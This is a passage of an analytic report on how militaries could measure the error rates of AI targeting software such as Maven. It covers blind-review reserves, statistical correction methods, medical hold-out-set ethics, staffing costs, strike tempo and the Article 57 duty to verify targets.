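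If the machine's error rate were 1 per cent, the same checker would save only about 8 per cent, because most of its flags would be false alarms. Chen and colleagues found a similarly small saving in images of skin lesions, of which 1.8 per cent showed melanoma. Their best model reduced the confirmed diagnoses needed from 1,334 to 1,296. The method would therefore help least when the machine is very accurate, which is also when it takes the most cases to measure the error rate precisely relative to its size.

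When the checker's predictions are poor, the original method can give a wider margin than human labels alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) fixes this with an adjustable weight, so that a useless checker counts for almost nothing. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses the weighted version to reduce human marking in software evaluation. But weighting cannot make up for a weak checker. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), language models' preferences correlated only weakly with people's, and the weighted method helped marginally.

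*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the checker is no more accurate than the model under test, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. It also shows that a checker can agree closely with the truth and still be biased. For example, a checker that approved every nomination from a machine with a 10 per cent error rate would agree with the truth 90 per cent of the time but report no errors.

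For a targeting office, the checker has to be a different system from the one under test. The tested machine labelled every nomination a target, so its labels cannot separate good nominations from bad ones, though its confidence scores might help. A checker that uses the same out-of-date records as the tested machine will make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the saving. The human verdicts in the formula must be adjudicated, because some of the blind reviewers' rejections are mistakes.

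### Replacing cases that developers have used

Developers will want the reserve's cases because the sites that the machine got wrong are ideal material for improving it. But a case they have trained on is no longer a fresh test, so it has to leave the test set before they see it.

The office should release complete batches. If developers took only the 40 cases in a batch of 400 that the machine had got wrong, it would have got all the remaining 360 right, and the existing version would appear to make no mistakes. With a new batch each quarter, the office could test on the latest batch and give developers the oldest for training. It would not run out as long as analysts kept making decisions without the machine. Batches not used for training would also have to expire, because a file on last year's front line is a poor test of current software.

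The office should release or retain all the files on a site together. If it released an old file on a warehouse but held back a newer one, the machine could learn the answer to the newer file from the old one. Chen and colleagues took the same precaution with the skin images by keeping all the pictures of each patient in the same part of the data.

Developers can also learn from a test set without training on it. If they try 30 settings and keep the one that scores best on the reserve, some of that setting's advantage will be luck. The office can prevent this by running the tests itself, reporting only the overall results and measuring the chosen version on a batch that was not used to choose it.

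The checking AI can learn from adjudicated cases more safely. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses the same labelled cases to train a predictor and to correct its estimates, so none need to be set aside for training. It predicts each case with a model that was not trained on that case. An office without a checker could build one this way, as long as nothing from those cases reached the targeting system.

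### How many cases retraining needs

Medical researchers have studied how many patients doctors should treat without a predictive model's risk scores so that developers can update the model. Updating raises a problem that testing alone does not. If doctors give preventive treatment to the patients a model rates as high-risk, fewer of those patients fall ill, and a new model trained on their records would underestimate the danger of the warning signs. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, propose treating a random group of patients according to usual practice, without the risk score, and training the next model on their outcomes.

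A larger group produces a better model but denies the current one to more people. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost for a population of $N$ as

$$\ell(n) = k_1 n + k_2(n)(N-n),$$

where $n$ people go without the score at an average cost of $k_1$ each. The other $N-n$ people have a score trained on those $n$ cases, at an average cost of $k_2(n)$.

A reserve has a single best size if the following conditions hold. The loss per person assessed without the score must not depend on how many people are assessed that way. More training data must make the model more useful, but with diminishing returns. A model trained on very few cases must be worse than no model, and one trained on enough cases must be better.

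Suppose, in an invented targeting example, that each decision without the machine leads to 0.05 more mistakes than a decision with an ideally trained machine, and that training on $n$ cases leaves the machine making $20/n$ more mistakes per decision than the ideal. The best size is then

$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{20N}{0.05}} = 20\sqrt{N}.$$

For 10,000 decisions, the force would make 2,000, or 20 per cent, without the machine. For a million, it would make 20,000, or 2 per cent, without it. The share falls with volume, as it does for a test, but the number of decisions made without the machine keeps growing because a better model benefits more decisions.

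Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied the method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. They assumed 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update every five years, so $N$ was about 400,000. The best reserve size was 10,271 women (90 per cent confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438), or about 2.6 per cent. A second method, which made fewer assumptions about how the model improves with data, gave 13,313. The expected number of pre-eclampsia cases over five years was nearly the same, at 8,172 and 8,164 respectively. The exact number matters little near the best size, and the researchers advise erring on the large side because results can worsen faster when the group is too small. They did not have the score's original data, so they estimated its learning curve from synthetic data made to resemble it.

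### What changes in war

Several of these assumptions would fail in a war. Decisions made without the machine would probably get worse as their number grew, because the same analysts would have less time for each. Analysts who had learned the machine's patterns might also apply them to cases where its answer was hidden. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning different people to the two groups of cases if this is a concern.

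More data might not improve the model either. The general argument for hold-out sets depends on conditions changing gradually, so a model trained on recent cases stays useful for a while. An enemy who learns what the machine looks for can move its launchers into barns within a week, and 10,000 cases from the previous month may then be less useful than 200 from the current one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that a sudden change would make an existing score unreliable, but point out that a hold-out set could still be used to reset the score afterwards. That would help a force only if the enemy then stayed predictable for long enough.

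The formula also needs data on outcomes and a common unit of harm. The researchers could count cases of pre-eclampsia, but a force often never learns whether a site was a lawful target, particularly if it did not attack (the selective labels problem). It would also have to decide how many missed rocket launchers are as bad as one bombed bakery. A force could draw the curve, but it would have little reason to trust the reserve size at the curve's minimum.

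Training labels are easier to collect for targeting than for pre-eclampsia, where aspirin changes whether a woman develops the condition. A machine's recommendation does not change whether a building is a barracks, so an office can get a label from a blind reviewer and an adjudicator while ordinary staff use the machine on the same case. The force would still have to deal with the machine's influence on what it films, but it would not need to withhold the machine from thousands of decisions just to collect labels.

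### Who bears the risk

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that withholding a useful score from a small group of patients, the hold-out set, is justified because the score would otherwise become inaccurate for everyone. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) accept that a hold-out set may be the only practical way to update some models, but they object that a benefit to the population does not by itself justify exposing particular patients to harm.

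Chislett and colleagues compare two real systems. One predicts which people in Scotland will need emergency hospital admission within a year. Withholding its score from a family doctor is unlikely to do immediate harm, because the doctor still knows the patient and can offer the same care. The other, the Epic Sepsis Model, warns hospital staff every 15 minutes about patients who may be developing a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers consider a hold-out set for this model a "gross violation" of research ethics, even with consent, because patients that ill cannot give it freely.

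How a hospital system chooses the group also matters. Random selection gives the most representative data, but it usually means not asking for consent. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but volunteers may differ from other patients, so the updated model may serve those other patients badly. Choosing entire hospitals or districts at random gives neighbours the same care, but standards then differ from place to place. Chislett and colleagues conclude that every option, including leaving the model as it is, breaches some principle.

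Patients in a hold-out group belong to the population that a better model will serve. In targeting, the people a false nomination would kill are mostly civilians on the other side, who have no say in the test and may never benefit from it. A missed target endangers the force's own soldiers and the people they protect. A commander who weighs only the risk of missed targets will undervalue the reserve.

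It is also unclear which group is worse off. Suppose staff with the machine make wrong decisions in 5 per cent of cases and analysts without it in 10 per cent. Withholding the machine from 400 decisions would then cause about 20 additional mistakes. If staff with the machine were instead wrong in 15 per cent of cases, using it for those decisions would cause about 20 additional mistakes. In medicine, doctors justify randomised trials partly by equipoise, meaning uncertainty about which treatment is better. Chislett and colleagues say a hold-out set normally lacks this justification, because hospitals use the score only once they believe it helps. The justification is stronger for targeting software, because no public evidence settles whether it helps. It would weaken if a reserve showed that the machine was better.

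Blind double review avoids most of this dilemma because one reviewer still uses the machine and the blind reviewer adds a second verdict. If the blind verdict raises a doubt, the force can investigate before it attacks. The main drawbacks are the analysts' hours and the delay. A force still faces the dilemma when it acts on decisions made entirely without the machine, for instance in a randomised trial or when it attacks targets that analysts nominated themselves.

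For those cases, a force could withhold the machine's recommendations to attack but not its warnings. If the software has found a school at the site, hiding that from everyone until after the strike would be like switching off the sepsis alarm. Someone outside the test should see every such warning and be able to stop the attack. The office can record the blind verdict first so that the warning does not affect the measurement. The Scottish example suggests starting with planned attacks on fixed sites, where there is time to correct a mistake. A launcher that may fire within minutes is closer to the sepsis case, and withholding a reliable warning about it would endanger the people in the rocket's path.

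## Can a reserve survive the demand for speed?

Armed forces buy targeting software largely to act faster with fewer people, while a reserve needs more people and sometimes more time. Few commanders would keep a reserve if it delayed every reviewed strike. But analysts can also review a strike while staff prepare it, or afterward, and the reserve then mainly takes up the analysts' time.

### How fast targeting has become

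Published figures about speed come from an exercise, a journalist, a company and military briefings, and they count different things.

The best-known figure comes from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 of the corps's staff, using the Maven Smart System in 2022, did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This was a demonstration by one unit, whose first experiment with Maven two years earlier had not gone especially well. The figure compares staff numbers and doesn't show whether the 20 people chose targets as accurately as the 2,000.

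Katrina Manson reports that Maven went from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day. According to GZERO Media, these figures measure how many targets the system can process, not how many are struck. Manson adds that the process now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check it.

In a March 2026 interview excerpted by Democracy Now!, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, made a larger claim. He said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 war took 50 to 100 people six months, while in the war on Iran one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Taken literally, those figures mean labour per target fell by a factor of at least 1,200. Palantir sells the software, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

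The operational counts come from the Pentagon. The United States announced that it had struck 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, as Manson told Democracy Now!. By 8 April 2026 the total had passed 13,000, according to General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in Free Press Journal's *US Hits Over 13,000 Targets, 13 American Troops Killed In Iran War*. That is about 325 a day over 40 days. The year's total is higher because there was a two-week bombing campaign in July and more strikes in September, as Aydogan (2026) reports in *US forces begin strikes on Iran's Revolutionary Guard targets*. None of these counts shows how many targets software had nominated.

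### American policy and the September hearing

The Pentagon's AI policy favours speed. One goal of its 2023 strategy was "fast, precise and resilient kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Its 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" force that redesigns its procedures around current AI, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). A separate 2023 directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, but it applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

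The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Senate's draft would give commanders "ultimate human responsibility" for lethal force, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). A force could satisfy a rule about who is responsible without knowing how often its software is wrong.

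The *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, comes closer to a test. Representative Don Beyer and three colleagues introduced it in July. For five years, it would require a commander or operator to verify each target of an AI-enabled system with a second source, or with data not generated exclusively by AI. The person verifying the target could already know the machine's answer. An old database entry typed in by a person might count as the second source, and such an entry contributed to the school strike in Minab.

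The bill would also make the Pentagon report how far the bill's verification requirements had prevented or delayed the use of force. To judge whether those requirements were worthwhile, Congress would still need to know how many of the prevented attacks would have been mistakes.

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House, held a hearing on AI in the military and human rights. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that the person approving them often lacks the time or information to challenge the system.

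Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked how far the Pentagon was "collecting data and verifying the target accuracy of all these 1000s of strikes". He proposed after-action reviews to check whether AI-assisted systems had identified targets correctly. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA wanted the Pentagon's annual civilian casualty reports to record whether AI was involved. Both proposals would produce useful evidence, but only about sites that forces attacked, so the selective labels problem would remain.

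Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned that staff may be unable to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation. This is less of a problem for a reserve, because the office compares the machine's answer with an independent one and does not have to explain how the machine reached it. But Chapa also said small changes in the input can produce very different outputs. The office would therefore have to save the exact data and software version behind each nomination, or a later rerun might give a different answer.

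### What 50 reviews a day would cost

Suppose an office does blind reviews of 50 nominations a day, and each takes four hours. That is 200 analyst-hours a day, or 25 people on eight-hour shifts. In eight days they would review 400 nominations, slightly more than the 385 needed to measure an error rate near 10 per cent to within 3 percentage points.

The four hours are a guess, and the cost rises in proportion to them.

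| Hours per review | Analyst-hours a day | People on eight-hour shifts | Analyst-hours for 385 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 7 | 385 |
| 4 | 200 | 25 | 1,540 |
| 12 | 600 | 75 | 4,620 |

An hour might be enough to review a tank in an open field, but an analyst who has to read months of intercepted calls about a house could need 12 hours. A force would have to time a few dozen reviews of each kind before it could decide how much time to allow for them.

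The number of people the office needs depends on the deadline as well as the hours of work. The 385 reviews take 1,540 hours whether the office finishes in eight days or 30, but over 30 days it would need only seven people, doing 13 reviews a day between them.

Besides reviewing, the office has to add sites that the machine did not nominate to the queue, prepare the files and have adjudicators settle the cases. Suppose it adds one such site for every two nominations, preparing a file takes an hour, and settling a nomination takes six. Each day would then require 300 hours of reviewing, 75 of preparation and 300 of adjudication, a total of 675 hours, or 13.5 for each nomination. The office would need 85 people to do this. Over a month it could manage with about 22.

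Even 25 reviewers would outnumber the 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps demonstration, so a commander with a staff that small would find the request absurd. Yet 85 reviewers would be only about 4 per cent of the 1,980 people whose work the software is said to have saved. But a force that has already cut or reassigned those people no longer has them to spare.

A force could not review every nomination blind. At 5,000 nominations a day and four hours per review, it would need 2,500 reviewers, more than the staff Maven is supposed to have replaced.

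### Before, beside or after the strike

A review takes the same number of hours whenever it happens, but its timing affects how long it delays the strike. The office can hold the strike until the blind verdict is in, run the review alongside the preparations, or review the case after the attack.

The earlier example of blind double review shows the difference. Ordinary staff approved 364 of the machine's 400 nominations, 60 of them wrongly. The blind reviewers rejected 44 of those 60, along with 16 real targets that the staff had approved. Suppose the force attacks everything its ordinary staff approve unless a blind reviewer objects in time, and a quarter of the attacks happen less than four hours after approval, before a blind reviewer can finish.

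| Timing of the blind review | Attacks that wait for a verdict | Wrong attacks stopped | Real targets held for adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the strike | 364 | 44 | 16 |
| Beside the preparations | 0 | 33 | 12 |
| After the strike | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A review before the strike best protects the people at the site under review, but not all of them, because the blind reviewers also missed 16 of the wrong nominations. The review delays 304 attacks on real targets by four hours, and 16 of those by longer while an adjudicator settles the doubt.

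Running the review alongside the preparations keeps three-quarters of that protection without making any attack wait for the result. It works only if the office can tell the strike cell about a doubt at once and someone there has the authority to call off the attack.

A review after the strike can protect only people in later cases. If it showed that a quarter of the wrong nominations came from out-of-date records, the force could correct the records before the next attack. Families of the dead might get an acknowledgement they would not otherwise receive, but the office should not describe the review as a safeguard for those killed.

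All three timings can produce the same estimate of the machine's error rate. For a review after the strike, the office has to copy the file at the moment of approval and hide the outcome from the reviewer, because an analyst who knows that children died at a site will find the playground in the photograph more easily. Adjudication may also be harder, because the bomb may have destroyed the evidence of what the building was used for.

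### Planned and fleeting targets

More than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets that Caine counted were "dynamic". A Pentagon briefing published by Iran Watch describes a dynamic target as one that changes, because of improved intelligence, while aircraft are already in the air. Its examples include a new launcher or a new location. Forces had presumably planned the remaining 9,000 or so in advance.

For planned air attacks there is usually time for a review. The American cycle for planning each day's sorties needs 72 hours of lead time, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. Preparing a file, reviewing it and settling any doubt would take 11 hours on the assumptions above, so the office could finish without delaying any aircraft. But Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also see AI as a chance to shorten the cycle. The review would barely fit if software cut the cycle to 12 hours, and at six hours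 the office could raise a doubt but would have no time to settle it.

Four hours is far too long when a target is fleeting. Manson told Democracy Now! that in one case the United States identified a Russian mobile missile launcher and Ukrainian forces hit it 18 minutes after hearing of it. Even Beyer's bill exempts missile defence from its verification rule, presumably because there is no time to check a second source when a missile is incoming.

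When a decision takes seconds, no review office can help, and the protection has to come from the person on the spot. Military Times recounts an older case from the hearing. In Kirkuk in 2004, an American squad leader named Nick Ellison met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were brothers of a bridegroom, celebrating a wedding.

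The office should still review fleeting targets afterwards, because errors may be more common among them. Suppose 5 per cent of 9,000 planned targets and 15 per cent of 4,000 fleeting ones are wrong. The force makes 450 mistakes on planned targets and 600 on fleeting ones, an overall rate of about 8 per cent. An office that reviewed only planned targets, because they are easier to schedule, would report a rate of 5 per cent and miss more than half of the mistakes.

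For a case like the Ukrainian launcher, the office could give the saved video to two blind reviewers, allowing one 18 minutes and the other four hours. The short review would show how well a person does without the machine under the same time pressure, and Mysyshyn told the hearing that tests should include realistic time pressure. The long review would lack that pressure but would be better evidence of what the object was.

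### The case for tempo

Delay can let a real target escape. If half of an enemy's mobile launchers move within four hours, a force that holds attacks on 50 of them for a four-hour review will miss about 25. A barracks will stay in place during the review, but the soldiers in it may leave.

Some launchers that escape will fire. On 30 August 2026, American forces struck Iranian rocket launchers that Central Command linked to laying mines in the Strait of Hormuz, according to AP's *US strikes targets in Iran as hostilities flare again* (2026). Central Command said the threat was imminent and the attack protected civilian sailors. If that is right, delaying the strike for a review would also have endangered people. Thirteen American service members had died in the war by 8 April.

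The pressure would be greater against a stronger enemy. Retired general David Deptula argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine that a targeting system designed for fighting insurgents is unlikely to suit a war with a country like China, where the pace and scale would be different. He was discussing the Pentagon's 2022 plan on civilian harm, but the same objection applies to a reserve.

The shortage of analysts may be an even stronger argument against the reserve than delay. Suppose the 25 blind reviewers come from ordinary review, where each check takes half an hour. In their 200 hours a day, they would have checked 400 nominations and, at the earlier rates, caught 20 wrong ones. If those nominations now go ahead unchecked, the force makes 20 more mistakes a day. Even if every strike waits for its blind review, the 50 daily reviews will stop only five or six wrong attacks that ordinary staff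 would have approved. Over the eight-day test, the reserve would cause about 116 more mistakes than it prevented.

A reserve that takes 25 analysts from ordinary review might later make up for the extra wrong approvals this causes. If its findings let developers cut the machine's error rate from 20 to 15 per cent, and the analysts return to ordinary review, there will be 15 fewer wrong approvals a day among the same 400 nominations. The force would then recover the loss in another eight days, but it will never do so if nobody acts on the findings. A force that cannot hire reviewers should therefore either let some nominations wait instead of sending them through unchecked, or run the reserve more slowly.

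Supporters of the software can also argue that slowing it down protects nobody if it makes fewer mistakes than people do. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that mistakes have persisted despite large staffs and rigorous procedures, and cite the 2015 bombing of a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. If, say, staff working by hand are wrong in 10 per cent of cases and staff using the machine in 5 per cent, a rule that pushes work back to manual methods would double the errors in that work.

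This argument is a reason not to adopt a rule that replaces the machine, but it isn't a reason not to measure how often the machine is wrong. Nobody can know that the machine makes fewer mistakes without comparing its answers with the truth in a fair sample of cases, and the force can keep using it at full speed while the office makes that comparison.

Delay may also do less harm than it seems. If Maven can process 5,000 targets a day and American forces struck about 325, something other than the supply of nominations may limit the number of strikes. In that case, a commander who holds 50 planned targets for review could send the aircraft to 50 others. Switching targets does not help when a launcher is about to fire, and some of the 5,000 may be repeats or objects that nobody would want to attack.

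### Before a campaign and in the lulls

Much of the review can happen when no one is in a hurry. At four hours per target, 25 people could have reviewed all 1,000 targets from the first day in Iran in 20 days. That is 4 to 8 per cent of the labour that Sankar says a list of that size needed in 2003. The review would have included the school in Minab, though reviewers would have needed recent images to recognise it as a school.

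A list reviewed in January can be out of date by the end of February if, for example, a family has moved into an abandoned guardhouse. The office could use software's speed to check targets as well as to find them. The software would compare new images with the ones the reviewers saw, and any site that had changed would go back for review. Feldstein told the hearing that AI can help to verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery.

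Pauses in a war also allow time for review. According to AP, the strikes of 30 August ended a month without military action. In that month, seven people could have carried out 385 blind reviews of nominations from the July bombing, using files saved at the time. These reviews would have come after the strike for sites already attacked, but before the next strike for any sites still on the target list.

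Analysts may not be free to review cases during a lull, because they need rest and commanders will want them to prepare for the next round of fighting. Nobody knows how long a lull will last, so the office should review cases in random order. If it began with the easiest files and fighting resumed after ten days, it would have an error rate for easy cases only. The results would also apply to the software used before the lull, so if that software were updated during the lull, the office would have to test the new version on the same files.

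### The duty to verify targets

The law already requires forces to spend some time on checking. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers the rule probably also customary law, and so binding on countries outside the treaty.

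Most legal writing on these systems concentrates on the person who approves the target. Wolf argues that the duty begins earlier. A force first decides which kinds of people or objects are lawful targets. It then chooses a method for sorting individuals into targets and non-targets, chooses the features the method will look for, does the sorting, and identifies and locates the target. A mistake at any of these stages can kill civilians, so he concludes that the duty covers all of them. He gives the example of a factory that lawyers have carefully confirmed as a military objective. If pilots then attack from too high to distinguish it from the civilian factories nearby, the lawyers' work does not protect civilians.

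States have generally understood "feasible" precautions to mean those that are practicable, given both humanitarian and military considerations, rather than every precaution possible. Wolf interprets a precaution as feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, which can include delay, demands on staff, danger to the force's own troops and a lower chance of hitting the target. Most rules of war do not allow this weighing. A commander cannot, for example, justify deliberately bombing a school by citing the military disadvantages of sparing it.

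Wolf pays particular attention to the features the software looks for. A soldier's uniform is usually a reliable sign of membership in an army. Where fighters don't wear uniforms, a system may combine many weak signs, such as frequent changes of phone or membership of a WhatsApp group that includes a known militant, but some civilians will show the same signs. The first possible precaution he names at this stage is to establish the false positive rate, by which he means the share of the system's nominations that are wrong.

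He gives two reasons. If the error rate is extremely high and the operators do not correct it, using the system may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which no military advantage can justify. If the rate is lower, the force still needs to know it to judge whether other precautions are worthwhile. Suppose a better set of features would halve the errors but delay the system's introduction. Among 1,000 nominations, halving a rate of two in ten prevents 100 false nominations, while halving a rate of one in 100 prevents five. The delay might be required in the first case but not in the second.

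### Does the duty require a reserve?

Wolf's analysis offers a possible argument for a reserve, though he does not mention one or blind review. A force has to take feasible precautions when it chooses how its software will recognise targets, and measuring the false-positive rate is one of them. A blind review of a random sample, with adjudication, measures that rate, whereas approval rates and ordinary spot checks do not. If the review runs alongside the strike or after it, the military burden is mostly staff time. A force that can spare the staff should therefore run the review.

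The argument supports a duty to measure errors more strongly than a duty to keep a reserve. Adjudicators could settle a random sample of nominations without blind reviewers, or developers could test the system on sites whose use is already known. Blind reviewers help by showing how many of the machine's errors ordinary staff let through. That number matters on Wolf's account because he judges the system together with the operators who are supposed to correct it.

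Article 57 also refers to verifying "the objectives to be attacked". A lawyer for the force could argue that a review after the strike does not verify that target, and that keeping statistics on past cases is good management rather than a legal duty. Wolf's view that the duty also covers the earlier choice of method and features partly answers this objection, because past cases are the evidence for that choice. But this is one scholar's interpretation, and a court might read the article more narrowly.

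The duty would not cover every part of a reserve in any case. It protects civilians from mistaken attack, so it gives no reason to look for real targets that the machine missed. Wolf treats missed targets as a military disadvantage. A force that has analysts search districts without the machine would do so for its own benefit.

The duty also varies with the situation because the military disadvantage of meeting it varies. Delaying a planned attack on a fixed building for four hours will often be feasible, but delaying an attack on a launcher that is about to fire often will not be. A large force with months to prepare can do more than a small one under invasion.

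Applying Wolf's test to measurement is circular, because the benefit of measuring depends on how many errors there are, which the force does not know until it has measured. A small pilot would help. If adjudicators found ten errors in 50 random nominations, the true error rate would probably be between 10 and 34 per cent, and it would be hard to argue that a fuller test was not worth the staff time. If they found none, the rate would probably be below 6 per cent, and the case for a fuller test would be weaker. At 13.5 hours per nomination, the pilot would take 17 people one working week.
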